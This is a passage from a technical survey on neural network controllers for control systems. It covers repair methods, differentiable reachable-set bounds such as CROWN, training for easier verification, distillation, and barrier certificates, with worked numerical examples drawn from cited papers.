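| Simple repair, ice | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Minimally deviating repair, ice | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 |

Zhou and colleagues then removed the ice. The simply repaired controller still steered inwards where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner lane boundary, which the original had not done. The minimally deviating controller stayed in its lane. It also no longer needed the safety controller, which took 0.39 seconds to compute an action, although the car needed one every 0.03 seconds.

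The formal problem requires safety in every state, but the algorithm checks only sampled runs, 20 per iteration on Mountain Car and 10 in the roundabout. The algorithm's objective is also an average, so it does not protect any particular state. The journal version of Lu and colleagues' work describes Zhou and colleagues' method as minimising the change in network parameters, but the method's definition compares actions. The whole-network baseline in Lu and colleagues' article imitates corrected runs, which is closer to simple repair.

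### When measures of preservation disagree

The braking car shows that the average change in action is a poor guide to whether a repair has made a controller unsafe. At 14 m and 10 m/s, braking at 1 m/s² for one step leaves just enough room to stop. Braking at 0.9 m/s² leaves the car 9.11 m from the obstacle with a stopping distance of 9.12 m, so it will crash. A repair that made this change in a few states would score almost perfectly on both the average action difference and the share of states where the action changed. A repair that made the car brake gently from 100 m away would change the action in many states and slow the car down without causing a collision.

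Repairs can also match on one of the two action measures and differ on the other. In Kresse and colleagues' cruise-control experiments, two repairs with the same average change affected very different shares of the states.

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) uses another measure, performance on the original task, to compare localized repair with global retraining. But if performance is measured by reward, a gain from removing heavily penalised failures can hide a loss elsewhere. Reward rose for this reason in the cruise-control repairs. Average speed can also hide failures. In the roundabout, the original controller averaged 8.0 m/s with and without ice, although the ice sent it out of its lane.

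Counting verified regions measures preservation in terms of safety, but the total can mislead because newly verified regions can offset lost proofs. On Mountain Car, the unprotected search lost 29 old proofs but still ended with 485 verified regions, compared with 469 for ISAR. An engineer who relies on the old proofs needs to know which regions kept them.

A region can also lose its proof while remaining safe, because new weights can loosen the verifier's bounds. On the underwater vehicle, the unprotected search lost nine proofs, but sampling found no failures in those regions. But on Mountain Car, it produced 29 newly failing regions. At most 11 of these can have been undecided before, so at least 18 of the 29 lost regions contained real failures.

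## Training on differentiable bounds of the reachable set

Training can tighten a verifier's bounds as well as loosen them. If the training loss includes the bounds, gradient descent can search for weights that keep the system safe and the bounds tight. Most such methods train a new controller, but a few start from an existing one and penalise departures from its actions, which makes them repair methods as well.

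### How bounds pass through a network

Bound propagation starts with a box of inputs and computes limits for each layer in turn. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, keeps one lower and one upper limit per neuron. For a weighted sum, the upper limit combines the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights. A ReLU turns the range −1 to 1 into 0 to 1.

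Interval propagation bounds each neuron separately, so it loses the relationship between neurons that depend on the same input. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval propagation gives an upper bound of 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two outputs are never both positive.

CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, keeps this connection by bounding the output with linear functions of the input:

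W_L·x + b_L ≤ N(x) ≤ W_U·x + b_U for every x in the box

For a ReLU network, it works as follows:

1. Compute limits l and u on the input z of each neuron.
2. Where l < 0 < u, enclose the ReLU between two straight lines. ReLU(z) is never above u(z − l)/(u − l) and never below αz, for any α between 0 and 1.
3. Start at the output and substitute these lines backwards, layer by layer, until both bounds depend only on the network's input.
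4. Find the highest value of the upper bound and the lowest value of the lower bound over the box.

In the |x| network, the two upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. Their sum is 1 because x cancels, so the upper limit is now exact.

CROWN can also bound sines, products and other operations that appear in models of motion, so it can bound the whole loop f(x, π(x)), not just the controller. Repeating the calculation on each resulting box gives a sequence of boxes that contain R(1), R(2) and so on.

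Every limit in this chain is computed from the controller's weights using sums, products, quotients and maximums, so automatic differentiation, which computes gradients in ordinary training, can also compute how each limit changes with each weight. The gradient can jump where a neuron's limit crosses zero, as it does for a ReLU in ordinary training.

### Bounds that reward doing nothing

Gradients of loose bounds can point the wrong way. For example, a system's next state might be x + u, where x starts between −1 and 1 and the controller applies u = −kx. The designer trains k to move the state towards zero.

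Suppose the next state is x + u, where u = −kx and x starts between −1 and 1. Interval bounds treat x and u as independent. Since u lies between −|k| and |k|, they only guarantee that the next state is within 1 + |k| of zero. This bound is smallest at k = 0, so training on it produces a controller that does nothing. Bounds that keep the dependence between x and u use x + u = (1 − k)x, which puts the next state within |1 − k| of zero. This bound is smallest at k = 1, where every starting state reaches zero in one step.

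For any k between 0 and 1, minimising the two bounds moves k in opposite directions, and the gap between the bounds grows with every step. At k = 0.5, the true half-width after ten steps is about 0.001, while repeated interval bounds give about 58. Penalising the distance from the goal doesn't help, because the centre of the box is zero for every k.

Cutting the initial set into slices can correct the direction. With ten slices, the outermost runs from 0.8 to 1, and interval arithmetic bounds its next state between 0.8 − k and 1 − 0.8k. The largest distance from zero across all the slices' bounds is now smallest at k = 1, where it is 0.2. The choice of loss also matters, because a loss on the total width of the slices' bounds would still favour k = 0.

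*Failing with Grace* (Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos, 2021) combines interval bounds with this kind of slicing. The method first trains a controller on recorded safe trajectories of a robot moving among obstacles, then retrains it with a penalty on the overlap between each cell's bounds and the unsafe states. It subdivides cells whose bounds overlap unsafe states and can merge others, so most of the computation goes to cells near obstacles.

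### Building a loss from the bounds

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) trains controllers entirely on CROWN's bounds, without a separate reward. The loss is a weighted sum of terms, each added up over the time steps.

| Term | What it measures | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Volume that the box shares with an obstacle or with the goal | Keep the box out of obstacles and move it into the goal |
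| Goal distance | Distance between the centres of the box and the goal | Steer towards the goal |
| Volume | Product of the box's widths | Keep the bounds tight |
| Invariance | Movement of the lower and upper limits between consecutive steps, late in the run | Make the boxes settle in one place |

For a box from l to u and an obstacle from a to b, the overlap in one dimension is:

max(0, min(u, b) − max(l, a))

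The overlap volume is the product of the overlap lengths in each dimension. In one dimension, a box from 1 to 3 overlaps an obstacle from 2.5 to 3.5 by 0.5. Lowering the box's upper limit by 0.1 reduces the overlap by 0.1, so training receives a useful gradient. But the gradient vanishes when the box covers the whole obstacle, because small changes to the box no longer change the overlap. It also vanishes when there is any gap between the box and the obstacle. For a simulated quadrotor, Chaudhury and colleagues therefore add a penalty that starts when a box comes within a distance of 1 of an obstacle's surface.

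The invariance term makes it more likely that a late box will lie inside the one before it. If one does, the safety proof extends to unlimited time.

### From perturbed weights to exact gradients

An earlier method used a verifier that gave no gradients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Verification in the Loop*, estimate them by changing the controller's weights slightly and running the verifier again. If d(θ) measures how far the reachable set stays from the unsafe states, the estimate for a perturbation p is:

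( d(θ + p) − d(θ − p) ) / 2p

When the sets overlap, d equals minus the size of the overlap. A similar score measures progress towards the goal. Updates continue until the verifier finds that the reachable set avoids the unsafe states and touches the goal, or they reach a limit. The reachable set can touch the goal even if some trajectories never arrive, so the method then divides the initial set and keeps the parts from which it can prove both safety and arrival.

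Wang and colleagues tested this on a cruise-control task and on the Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear system with two state variables. Training led to proofs on both tasks after roughly 55 to 65 updates. On the oscillator, one distance measure gave a proof for the whole initial set and the other for only 60% of it. Controllers from ordinary reinforcement learning needed over 13,000 updates, and the verifier could not prove any of them correct.

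However, each verified update is slow. On the oscillator, an update took about 86 seconds, and all 55 took almost 80 minutes. Tighter bounds raised the time per update to 115 seconds but reduced the number of updates to 40, so the total time hardly changed. The controllers were also tiny. The cruise controller had two parameters, and the oscillator's network had two hidden neurons.

The method failed when Wang and colleagues tried to train a neural network for 75 steps of cruise control. The task needs a controller that responds steeply to small changes in the state, which made the bounds very loose. Perturbing the weights sometimes left the computed reachable set unchanged, and training then had no gradient. Wang and colleagues instead trained a network for the first six steps, to avoid a collision, and a linear controller for the next 50, to reach the goal.

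With CROWN, one backward pass gives the gradient for every weight. Chaudhury and colleagues report a training time of 44.52 seconds on the Van der Pol system, compared with 187.60 seconds for numerical gradients. The 187.60 seconds comes from their own replication and is far below the time Wang and colleagues published, so the roughly fourfold speedup applies only to that implementation.

A harder test used a unicycle, a simple vehicle model whose controller sets the speed and turning rate. The vehicle had to travel from near (0, 1) to a goal at (7, 7) past two obstacles. The controller trained with numerical gradients was sensitive to its starting state. A linear controller trained on CROWN's bounds avoided the obstacles in simulation, but its reachable-set bounds touched one. A neural network with three hidden layers reached the goal in 24 steps, and its bounds stayed clear of both obstacles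 throughout. The numerical method used a slightly different loss, so the gradients may not explain the whole gap in performance.

Another unicycle experiment changed only the weight on the volume term. Controllers trained with weights of 0.05 and 4 behaved almost identically in simulation, but the larger weight gave much tighter bounds. Training can therefore make a controller easier to verify while hardly changing its behaviour.

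The invariance term also worked on the unicycle. The box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, which proves that the vehicle never leaves the earlier box. That box is about 5.5 units long, while the goal is one unit long, so the vehicle provably stays near the goal but may not be in it.

The quadrotor model has six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. The bounds on its reachable set avoided two obstacles at all 20 steps of 0.4 seconds. As with the unicycle, the proof covers the states at each step but not the motion between steps.

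### A low loss is not a proof

With a weighted loss, training can produce a controller whose bounds still touch an obstacle, because an improvement elsewhere can outweigh the violation. In the first unicycle experiment, the goal distance has a weight of 8 and the obstacle overlap a weight of 15. (The published obstacle weight is −15, which would reward collisions and is presumably a misprint.) An overlap of 0.01 adds 0.15 to the loss, but moving the centre of one box 0.02 closer to the goal removes 0.16.

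A high loss does not mean that the controller has failed. The quadrotor's loss ended at 2,382, although the bounds on its reachable set avoided both obstacles at every step. Terms such as goal distance stay positive while the quadrotor is flying to its goal, even on a safe route.

A proof requires a separate check that the boxes computed with the final weights meet the specification. The check must cover the whole initial set, even if training used only samples from it. Any later change to the weights invalidates the result.

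If the check fails, the engineer can train for longer, use a tighter verifier or divide the initial set. Vlantis and colleagues also use the overlap between a cell's bounds and the unsafe states as a worst-case limit on the violation. For example, if the bounds extend at most 5 cm into an obstacle, the robot's next position cannot be more than 5 cm inside it. The engineer can then judge whether a violation of that size is tolerable, but the controller has still not been proved safe.

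### Continuous motion and longer horizons

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) extends differentiable bounds to continuous-time systems. Its tool, DiffReach, represents a set of states with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the approximation error. For example, if a state starts at some z between −1 and 1 and decays according to dx/dt = −x, then after 0.1 seconds it equals 0.9z plus an error between −0.005 and 0.005.

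DiffReach alternates between the controller and the physical system:

1. CROWN encloses the controller's action with a linear function of z plus an error interval.
2. DiffReach holds this action constant until the controller's next decision and follows the motion in short time steps, with a new Taylor model for each.

Earlier tools typically converted the Taylor model into plain intervals before applying CROWN, which discards how the action depends on the state. DiffReach keeps the state and action as functions of the same z. In the example with x + u, the state is z and the action is −kz, so the next state is (1 − k)z and its bounds are tightest at k = 1. To make this possible, Shen and Chou require CROWN's lower and upper bounds to have the same slope, so that the result is again a linear function plus an interval.

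For training, they add a penalty to the controller's usual tracking loss:

λ × log(1 + sum of the box widths over all time steps)

The logarithm keeps very large boxes from dominating the gradients. Adding the widths prevents a very narrow dimension from offsetting a very wide one, as it can in the volume term.

Early in training, bounds over long horizons can grow so large that their gradients are of little use. Shen and Chou therefore begin with a single step and gradually lengthen the horizon, while shrinking the radius of the initial set to its intended value.

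The experiments covered controllers and neural models of the dynamics for a quadrotor and for a robot that pushes a T-shaped block. Across 1,000 random initial sets, penalizing the size of the bounds during training made them much tighter and made tracking or prediction slightly worse. Because the penalty covers only the size of the bounds, it does not establish that a controller avoids any particular obstacle. When the dynamics model is a neural network, the bounds hold for that network but not necessarily for the real robot.

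The bounds also loosen over longer runs. Shen and Chou compared the volume of the bounds with the volume of the states found by dense sampling. For the quadrotor controller, the median ratio rose from 1.9 at the original horizon to 18.6 at five times that length. The second figure excludes the 42% of trajectories whose bounds became infinite, so it understates the loosening. Splitting the initial set into eight parts along the orientation angles reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite bounds to 24%.

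### Combining the bounds with reinforcement learning

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) uses differentiable bounds to train controllers that a verifier can prove safe for a fixed number of steps. As in DiffReach, training starts with a short horizon and gradually extends it. Because each update changes the weights only slightly, the method can also verify incrementally instead of starting afresh.

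Wu and colleagues also train several controllers, each for different initial states. This reduces the conflict that Lu and colleagues faced when a single set of weights had to work from every initial state. In experiments with both fixed and moving obstacles, Wu and colleagues' method clearly outperformed other safe reinforcement learning methods.

The guarantee covers only the chosen number of steps and holds for a neural network model of the dynamics. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee over limited steps is weaker than a proof for unlimited time, which would require an invariant set or a barrier certificate. They argue it is more practical because it can cover a whole episode of the task.

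Sensor errors are the focus of Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Adversarial training, the usual approach, looks for the single most harmful error at each state and trains against it. Wendl and colleagues instead pass a box containing every possible error through the controller. They enclose the resulting actions in a zonotope, a set of the form:

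c + Gβ, with every entry of β between −1 and 1

The vector c is the centre of the set, and the columns of G are directions in which the set extends. The algorithm also trains a critic, a second network that predicts the future reward of an action. The controller's update raises the critic's prediction at the centre of the set and penalises the size of both the set of actions and the set of the critic's predictions.

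The penalty on the action set again favors a controller that does nothing. In the example with u = −kx, the action set has width 2|k|, which is smallest at k = 0, so the reward has to counteract this effect. The penalty on the critic's predictions can also help, because the critic receives the state and action together, with the dependence between them intact. A weight ω between 0 and 1 balances the two penalties.

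Wendl and colleagues report that several verification tools could certify their controllers for sensor errors up to nine times larger than with standard reinforcement learning. The training makes the controllers easier to certify, but the certificates come from running the tools afterward.

### Controllers that act on camera images

Cameras add a further difficulty because no simple formula gives the image a robot will see in a given state. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) train an image generator g(s, z) that produces an image from the state s and a list z of ten numbers representing variations such as lighting and road texture.

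The method repairs a working controller. It penalises both departures from the original controller's actions and growth of the verified bounds over K steps. It trains more on initial states that are hard to verify, and it gradually increases K.

The final verification samples N initial states and checks each one against every possible z. If V of them pass, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of all initial states that are safe for K steps is at least:

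V/N − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

Ma, Wu and colleagues used 2,000 initial states. If all of them passed, one could conclude with 95% confidence that the controller is safe when started from at least 97% of initial states. The 97% applies to the distribution from which the states were drawn, so it may not hold if the vehicle usually starts elsewhere.

This result also assumes, without proof from Ma, Wu and colleagues, that the generator can produce an image within a known distance of every image the real camera might record. Their generator produces greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels, and they adapted it to a miniature racing car with just 400 photographs. On the racing car and in simulations of an aircraft and a car, the method gave higher guaranteed probabilities than three other safe-control methods, including that of Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik.

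In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seek a narrower guarantee for robot arms whose camera may shift slightly. They freeze the large image network because bounds computed through it would be too loose to use. They then compress its output to 32 numbers and pass a zonotope around those numbers through the small network that chooses the actions. The training loss penalises both departures from recorded behaviour and the width of the resulting action set.

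After training, they move the camera at random by up to 1 degree and 1 mm along each axis. For each of 200 calibration runs, they record the largest change in action caused by the shift. With at least 99% probability, the largest change in a new run drawn in the same way will be no greater than the 199th smallest of these values.

On a task in which the arm puts a bowl in a drawer, the median limit over three training runs was 0.191 with imitation alone, 0.138 with adversarial training and 0.111 with set-based training. One of the three adversarially trained controllers fell short of the required 85% success rate. Even after set-based training, the deterministic bounds remained loose, at a median of 16 times the largest change an attack found. For the other training methods, the ratio was over 500.

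The 99% limit applies to the change in action at recorded states, with everything except the camera held fixed. It does not cover how small changes add up once the arm moves to different states, nor does it rule out a collision.

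## What makes a controller easy to verify, and whether repair undoes it

Chaudhury and colleagues found with their unicycle that two controllers can behave almost identically, yet a verifier can bound one much more tightly than the other. The difference comes from network properties such as how steeply the output changes and how many neurons could be either on or off in the states the verifier covers. Training can improve these properties, but a later repair may worsen them and make the controller harder to prove safe.

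### Undecided neurons, steep slopes and thin margins

A ReLU neuron is stable over a box of states if its input keeps the same sign throughout the box. A verifier can then replace the neuron with zero or with its input. An exact verifier may have to consider both cases for each unstable neuron, so these neurons account for much of its running time. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) therefore expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable.

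CROWN avoids this case-splitting, but undecided neurons loosen its bounds. If a neuron's input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, CROWN's linear upper bound exceeds the neuron's true output by −lu/(u − l) when the input is zero. This gap is 0.5 for inputs between −1 and 1, about 0.1 for inputs between −0.1 and 1.9, and zero for a stable neuron.

A wider network has more neurons that may be undecided, and in a deeper network, errors in the bounds build up across layers. On digit-recognition networks, Xiao and colleagues' best interval method overestimated the number of undecided neurons by less than 0.4% in the first two layers but by up to 37% in the third.

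The Lipschitz constant L measures how steep a controller is. If two states are a distance d apart, the controller's outputs differ by at most L × d. The exact constant is hard to compute, so researchers often compute an upper bound by multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector. Four layers with a factor of 2 give a bound of 16, and four with a factor of 3 give 81. The bound can be too high, as it is for the |x| network from the previous section, where the bound is 2 but the true constant is 1.

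In a closed loop, this growth repeats at every step. Suppose x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1u(t), where u is the controller's action. Two states that start a distance d apart are at most (1 + 0.1L)ᵗ × d apart after t steps. For an initial set 0.01 wide, the limits are:

| Lipschitz constant | Growth per step | Width after 10 steps | Width after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.58 | 33 |
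| 10 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 10,486 |

These are worst cases, and the real system may behave much better. For example, the controller u = −10x has a Lipschitz constant of 10 but takes every state to zero in one step, which we can't infer from the constant alone.

The safety margin also affects how much computation a proof takes. Suppose a quantity F must be positive everywhere in a region one unit long in each dimension, and its smallest value there, the margin, is m. A simple verifier could divide the region into boxes, evaluate F at the centre of each box and subtract the most that F can change from there within the box. In the worst case, it needs about L/(2m) boxes along each dimension, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of F. With L = 10 and m = 0.1, that is 2,500 boxes in two dimensions and 6.25 million in four. Halving m multiplies the four-dimensional number by 16.

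Modern verifiers use boxes more efficiently. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that computes a linear lower bound on each box and splits only the boxes where this bound is inconclusive. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It still has to split more often when functions are steep or margins are thin.

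Controllers with one action per cell avoid most of these problems, because the verifier looks up the action instead of bounding it. The Docking2D results give some evidence of this. Kresse and colleagues saw no failures when they simulated the benchmark's own tanh network from their initial region, but no competition tool had certified it even from a smaller region. The weightless controller they certified after changing five cells earned almost the same reward (3.07, compared with 3.10). They also used a different verifier, so the representation may not explain the whole difference.

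### Training for stable neurons and sparse weights

Xiao and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for each neuron whose computed limits are l and u:

−tanh(1 + u × l)

The product u × l is positive if both limits have the same sign and negative if the neuron is undecided. The penalty is close to −1 for limits of 1 and 2, zero for −1 and 1, and close to +1 for −3 and 3. Because the penalty changes smoothly, gradient descent can gradually push a neuron towards being always on or always off. Counting the undecided neurons would give no useful gradient.

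They also made the weights sparse by setting many of them to zero. ℓ1 regularisation, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, pushes them towards zero, and pruning removes the small ones that remain. The verifier then has fewer variables to handle.

The tests used image classifiers, not controllers. For each handwritten digit, the verifier tried to prove that the network's answer stays correct when each pixel can change by up to 10% of the brightness range. Each row of the table adds one measure to those above it.

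| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Images proved robust | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| + ℓ1 regularisation | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| + pruning of small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| + pruning of ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |

The average time in the first row is not directly comparable with the others, because that row covers only 100 images and had a time limit of one hour per image instead of two minutes. Adding the stability penalty raised the share of images proved robust to 94.33% and cut the average time to 0.49 seconds.

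These gains may not carry over fully to controllers. If every neuron is stable over a box, the network is linear there. This restricts the network little when the box contains only small changes to a single image. But a controller's reachable set can cover a large part of the state space, where a linear controller may perform poorly. A closed-loop verifier also has to bound the dynamics, and stable neurons do not make that easier.

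### Distilling a controller into a smoother network

Distillation trains a student network to imitate an existing teacher. In *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems* (2019), Fan, Huang and colleagues used it to obtain a controller with a smaller Lipschitz constant. They first tested how much this constant affects three verification tools. For each tool, they trained three networks with different Lipschitz constants to imitate the same optimal controller, then tried to prove that each network brings a system with two state variables to its target within 30 steps.

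| Tool | Lipschitz constant | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachNN | 9.34 | Proved | 1,063 s |
| ReachNN | 100 | Not proved | 6,668 s |
| ReachNN | 390 | Stopped after 5 steps | 13 hours |
| Verisig | 11.3 | Stopped after 22 steps | 11.5 s |
| Verisig | 100 | Stopped after 14 steps | 11.2 s |
| Verisig | 400 | Stopped after 5 steps | 3.0 s |
| Sherlock | 8.3, 50 and 93.6 | All proved | 6.0 s each |

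A smaller Lipschitz constant helps some verifiers much more than others. ReachNN approximates the controller with a polynomial and estimates the error by sampling. Part of its error bound equals the Lipschitz constant times the spacing between samples, so if the constant is 42 times larger, the samples must be 42 times closer together to keep that part the same. With two state variables, that means about 1,700 times as many samples. Verisig does not use the constant directly, but its bounds also loosened on steeper networks. Sherlock was barely affected, although the steepest network it was tested on had a constant of only 93.6.

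The distillation method aims to match the teacher's actions and bring the Lipschitz constant down to a target. Fan and colleagues argue that a weighted sum of the two losses is hard to tune, so they combine the gradients directly. If the gradients broadly agree, the update follows the direction halfway between them. If they conflict, the method removes the part of the imitation gradient that would increase the Lipschitz error. For example, with an imitation gradient of (2, 1) and a Lipschitz gradient of (−1, 1), the method steps against (1.5, 1.5). A small step improves the imitation and leaves the Lipschitz error almost unchanged.

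They report substantially better reachability results for a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal and avoid obstacles. Fan, Huang and colleagues later included this distillation as an optional step in the tool ReachNN*.

*Cocktail* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) compared verification with and without such smoothing. Its teacher combines two existing controllers, using weights set for each state by reinforcement learning. The teacher was distilled into one student by plain imitation and into another by robust distillation, which penalises large network weights and, in a random share of training steps, shifts the state in the direction that most increases the imitation error. The student must still match the teacher's action for the unshifted state, so it learns to respond similarly to nearby states.

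| System | Student | Lipschitz constant | Safe simulated runs | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | Plain | 20.5 | 98.4% | About 11 hours |
| Van der Pol oscillator | Robust | 7.6 | 98.8% | About 32 minutes |
| Three-variable system | Plain | 12.1 | 97.6% | Memory error after 12 steps |
| Three-variable system | Robust | 7.1 | 99.0% | Proved for 15 steps within minutes |
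| Cart and pole | Plain | 126.1 | 99.0% | – |
| Cart and pole | Robust | 72.5 | 98.6% | – |

On the oscillator, the verifier computed a set of states that the system never leaves. The robust student's set was larger and about 20 times faster to compute. These results are strong, but each system had only one pair of students, and the proof for the three-variable system covered an initial box at most 0.01 wide in any direction. The safety rates come from 500 simulated runs, so the differences on the oscillator and the cart are only two runs each.

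A controller can also be too smooth for its task. One of the original controllers for the three-variable system had a Lipschitz constant of only 0.72 but was safe in just 88.6% of runs.

A proof about the student does not automatically apply to the teacher. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) describes distillation into simpler architectures and notes that it preserves accuracy without making the two networks equivalent. The engineer has to either deploy the student or prove a limit on how far the two networks' outputs can differ. Chen, Mo and colleagues, in *Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation*, compute such a limit for an original and a compressed network and use distillation to reduce it. If the actions never differ by more than ε, a verifier can add ±ε to the student's action, and a successful proof also covers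 the teacher.

Distilling a repaired controller is risky for the same reason. The student could match the repaired controller closely on average and still reintroduce a failure that is confined to a small region.

### How repair can undo these properties

Fine-tuning may make a controller steeper, because the states it corrects often lie close to states whose actions it should preserve. At 10 m/s, the earlier braking controller brakes at 2 × ReLU(14.5 − p), so its output changes by at most 2 m/s² per metre. If an engineer retrains it to brake fully at 14 m and still coast at 14.5 m, a network that fits both examples must change its output by 5 m/s² within half a metre. Its average slope over that half metre is five times the original maximum.

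It is unknown whether this happens often in practice. None of the repair experiments described so far compares Lipschitz constants or numbers of undecided neurons before and after fine-tuning. Repair could also make the controller easier to verify if the engineer assigns the same corrected action to a whole neighbourhood of states, as in robust distillation.

A REASSURE patch has steep edges by design. The patch in the earlier example raises the braking rate by 2 m/s² within 0.1 m, a slope ten times the original. A wider edge would be less steep but would change more of the old behaviour. The patch also adds ReLU neurons that are undecided in any box crossing its edge. Sotoudeh and Thakur's decoupled networks can have jumps. A network with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant, so ReachNN's error limit does not apply to it.

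Sometimes the verifier cannot process the repaired network. Kresse and colleagues used REASSURE to patch a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 ReLU neurons. They checked controllers of this kind with NCubeV, which tests whether a network always follows a proved rule for which actions are safe in each state. The patch took 88 seconds to build, added 2,350 parameters and changed the action by only 0.003 on average, but NCubeV could not check the patched network because it does not support that architecture. NCubeV did certify the fine-tuned networks, although their behaviour had changed far more.

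This result reflects a limit of the tool and is not evidence that the patched controller was unsafe. An engineer could rewrite the original network and its parallel patch as a single chain of ReLU layers, using extra neurons to carry values forward, but the larger network might take much longer to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN accepts any combination of supported operations, including parallel branches, so it might handle the patched network directly. Kresse and colleagues don't report trying either approach.

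ReachECO avoids the compatibility problem because its circuit patches use the same grid of cells as the original controller. The control action may jump at the edge of a patch, but the verifier already splits its boxes at cell boundaries and looks up one action on each side. A repair can still increase the verifier's running time, because neighbouring cells with different actions can send the system in different directions and give the verifier more boxes to follow.

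### Proofs before and after repair

No repair experiment described so far compares the same verifier's running time on the same initial set before and after repair. Kresse and colleagues report times that combine repair and verification, which do not show whether verification became slower from one round of retraining to the next.

Lu and colleagues' ISAR experiments come closest, because they counted verified regions before and after repair. ISAR increased the number of proofs on both systems. The share of proofs among regions without a known failure gives a less favourable picture:

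| System and controller | Regions without a known failure | Proved safe | Share proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, original | 1,104 | 141 | 12.8% |
| Annealing without protection | 1,834 | 132 | 7.2% |
| ISAR | 1,834 | 173 | 9.4% |
| Mountain Car, original | 377 | 366 | 97.1% |
| Annealing without protection | 537 | 485 | 90.3% |
| ISAR | 490 | 469 | 95.7% |

The share fell after every repair, and fell further without protection. The new weights may have loosened the verifier's bounds. The newly repaired regions may also have thin safety margins, since ISAR counts a region as repaired once all its samples succeed, however narrowly. Some of these regions may still contain failures that the samples missed. Telling these explanations apart would require the width of the verifier's bounds and the safety margin in each region, but Lu and colleagues report only the counts.

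## Training a controller together with a barrier certificate

The proofs in the earlier sections mostly follow a system forward from its initial states, and the bounds tend to loosen with every step. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state. It avoids the accumulated looseness because checking it involves only one step of the system, yet it proves safety for all time. An engineer can train a neural network to serve as B together with the controller, until a verifier confirms that B is a valid certificate for that controller.

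### Three conditions that prove safety

For a closed loop x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), a function B is a barrier certificate if it meets three conditions:

- **Start condition:** B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x.
- **Unsafe condition:** B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- **Step condition:** B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ c × B(x) for every state x with B(x) ≤ 0, where c is a fixed factor between 0 and 1.

The system starts where B is zero or negative. When B(x) is zero or negative, so is c × B(x), so the step condition keeps B at or below zero in the next state and in every state after that. B is positive in every unsafe state, so the system never reaches one. The factor c limits how fast the system may approach the boundary where B = 0. With c = 0.25, for example, a state with B = −1 can only lead to a state where B is at most −0.25.

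The small system from the section on reachable-set bounds illustrates the conditions. Its next state is x + u, and the controller is u = −kx. Suppose the initial states have |x| ≤ 0.5 and the unsafe states have |x| ≥ 2. With k = 0.5, the next state is 0.5x, and B(x) = x² − 1 is a valid certificate with c = 0.25. B is at most −0.75 on the initial states and at least 3 on the unsafe ones. After one step, B equals 0.25x² − 1, which is always less than cB(x) = 0.25x² − 0.25.

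With k = −0.5, the next state is 1.5x, and the same B fails. The state 0.9 is a counterexample, because it leads to 1.35 and B rises from −0.19 to 0.82. No other choice of B would work, since a system that starts at 0.5 exceeds 2 after four steps.

A proof can fail because of an unsuitable certificate, as well as an unsafe controller, loose bounds or a wrong model. With k = 1.5, the next state is −0.5x, so the system is safe and x² − 1 certifies it. Suppose training instead produces B(x) = (x + 0.6)(x − 1.8). This function meets the start and unsafe conditions, but the state 1.8 leads to −0.9, where B rises from 0 to 0.81. The proof therefore fails, although only the certificate needs to change.

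These conditions cover the states at each step but not the motion between steps. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use a version for continuous motion, dx/dt = f(x). Its step condition becomes:

∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0

The left side is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. If B is always falling when it reaches zero, it can never become positive.

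### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function requires only that some available action meet the step condition in each state where B(x) ≤ 0. It describes what the system and its actuators can do, whichever controller is in charge. (Most papers on the subject use h = −B, so that safe states have h ≥ 0.)

For the braking car, B(p, v) = v²/10 − p is a control barrier function. It is positive exactly on the losing set, and full braking leaves it unchanged from one step to the next, so a car outside the losing set can always stay outside by braking fully. But B does not certify the controller that coasts at 14 m and 10 m/s, because coasting takes the car to 9 m and raises B from −4 to 1.

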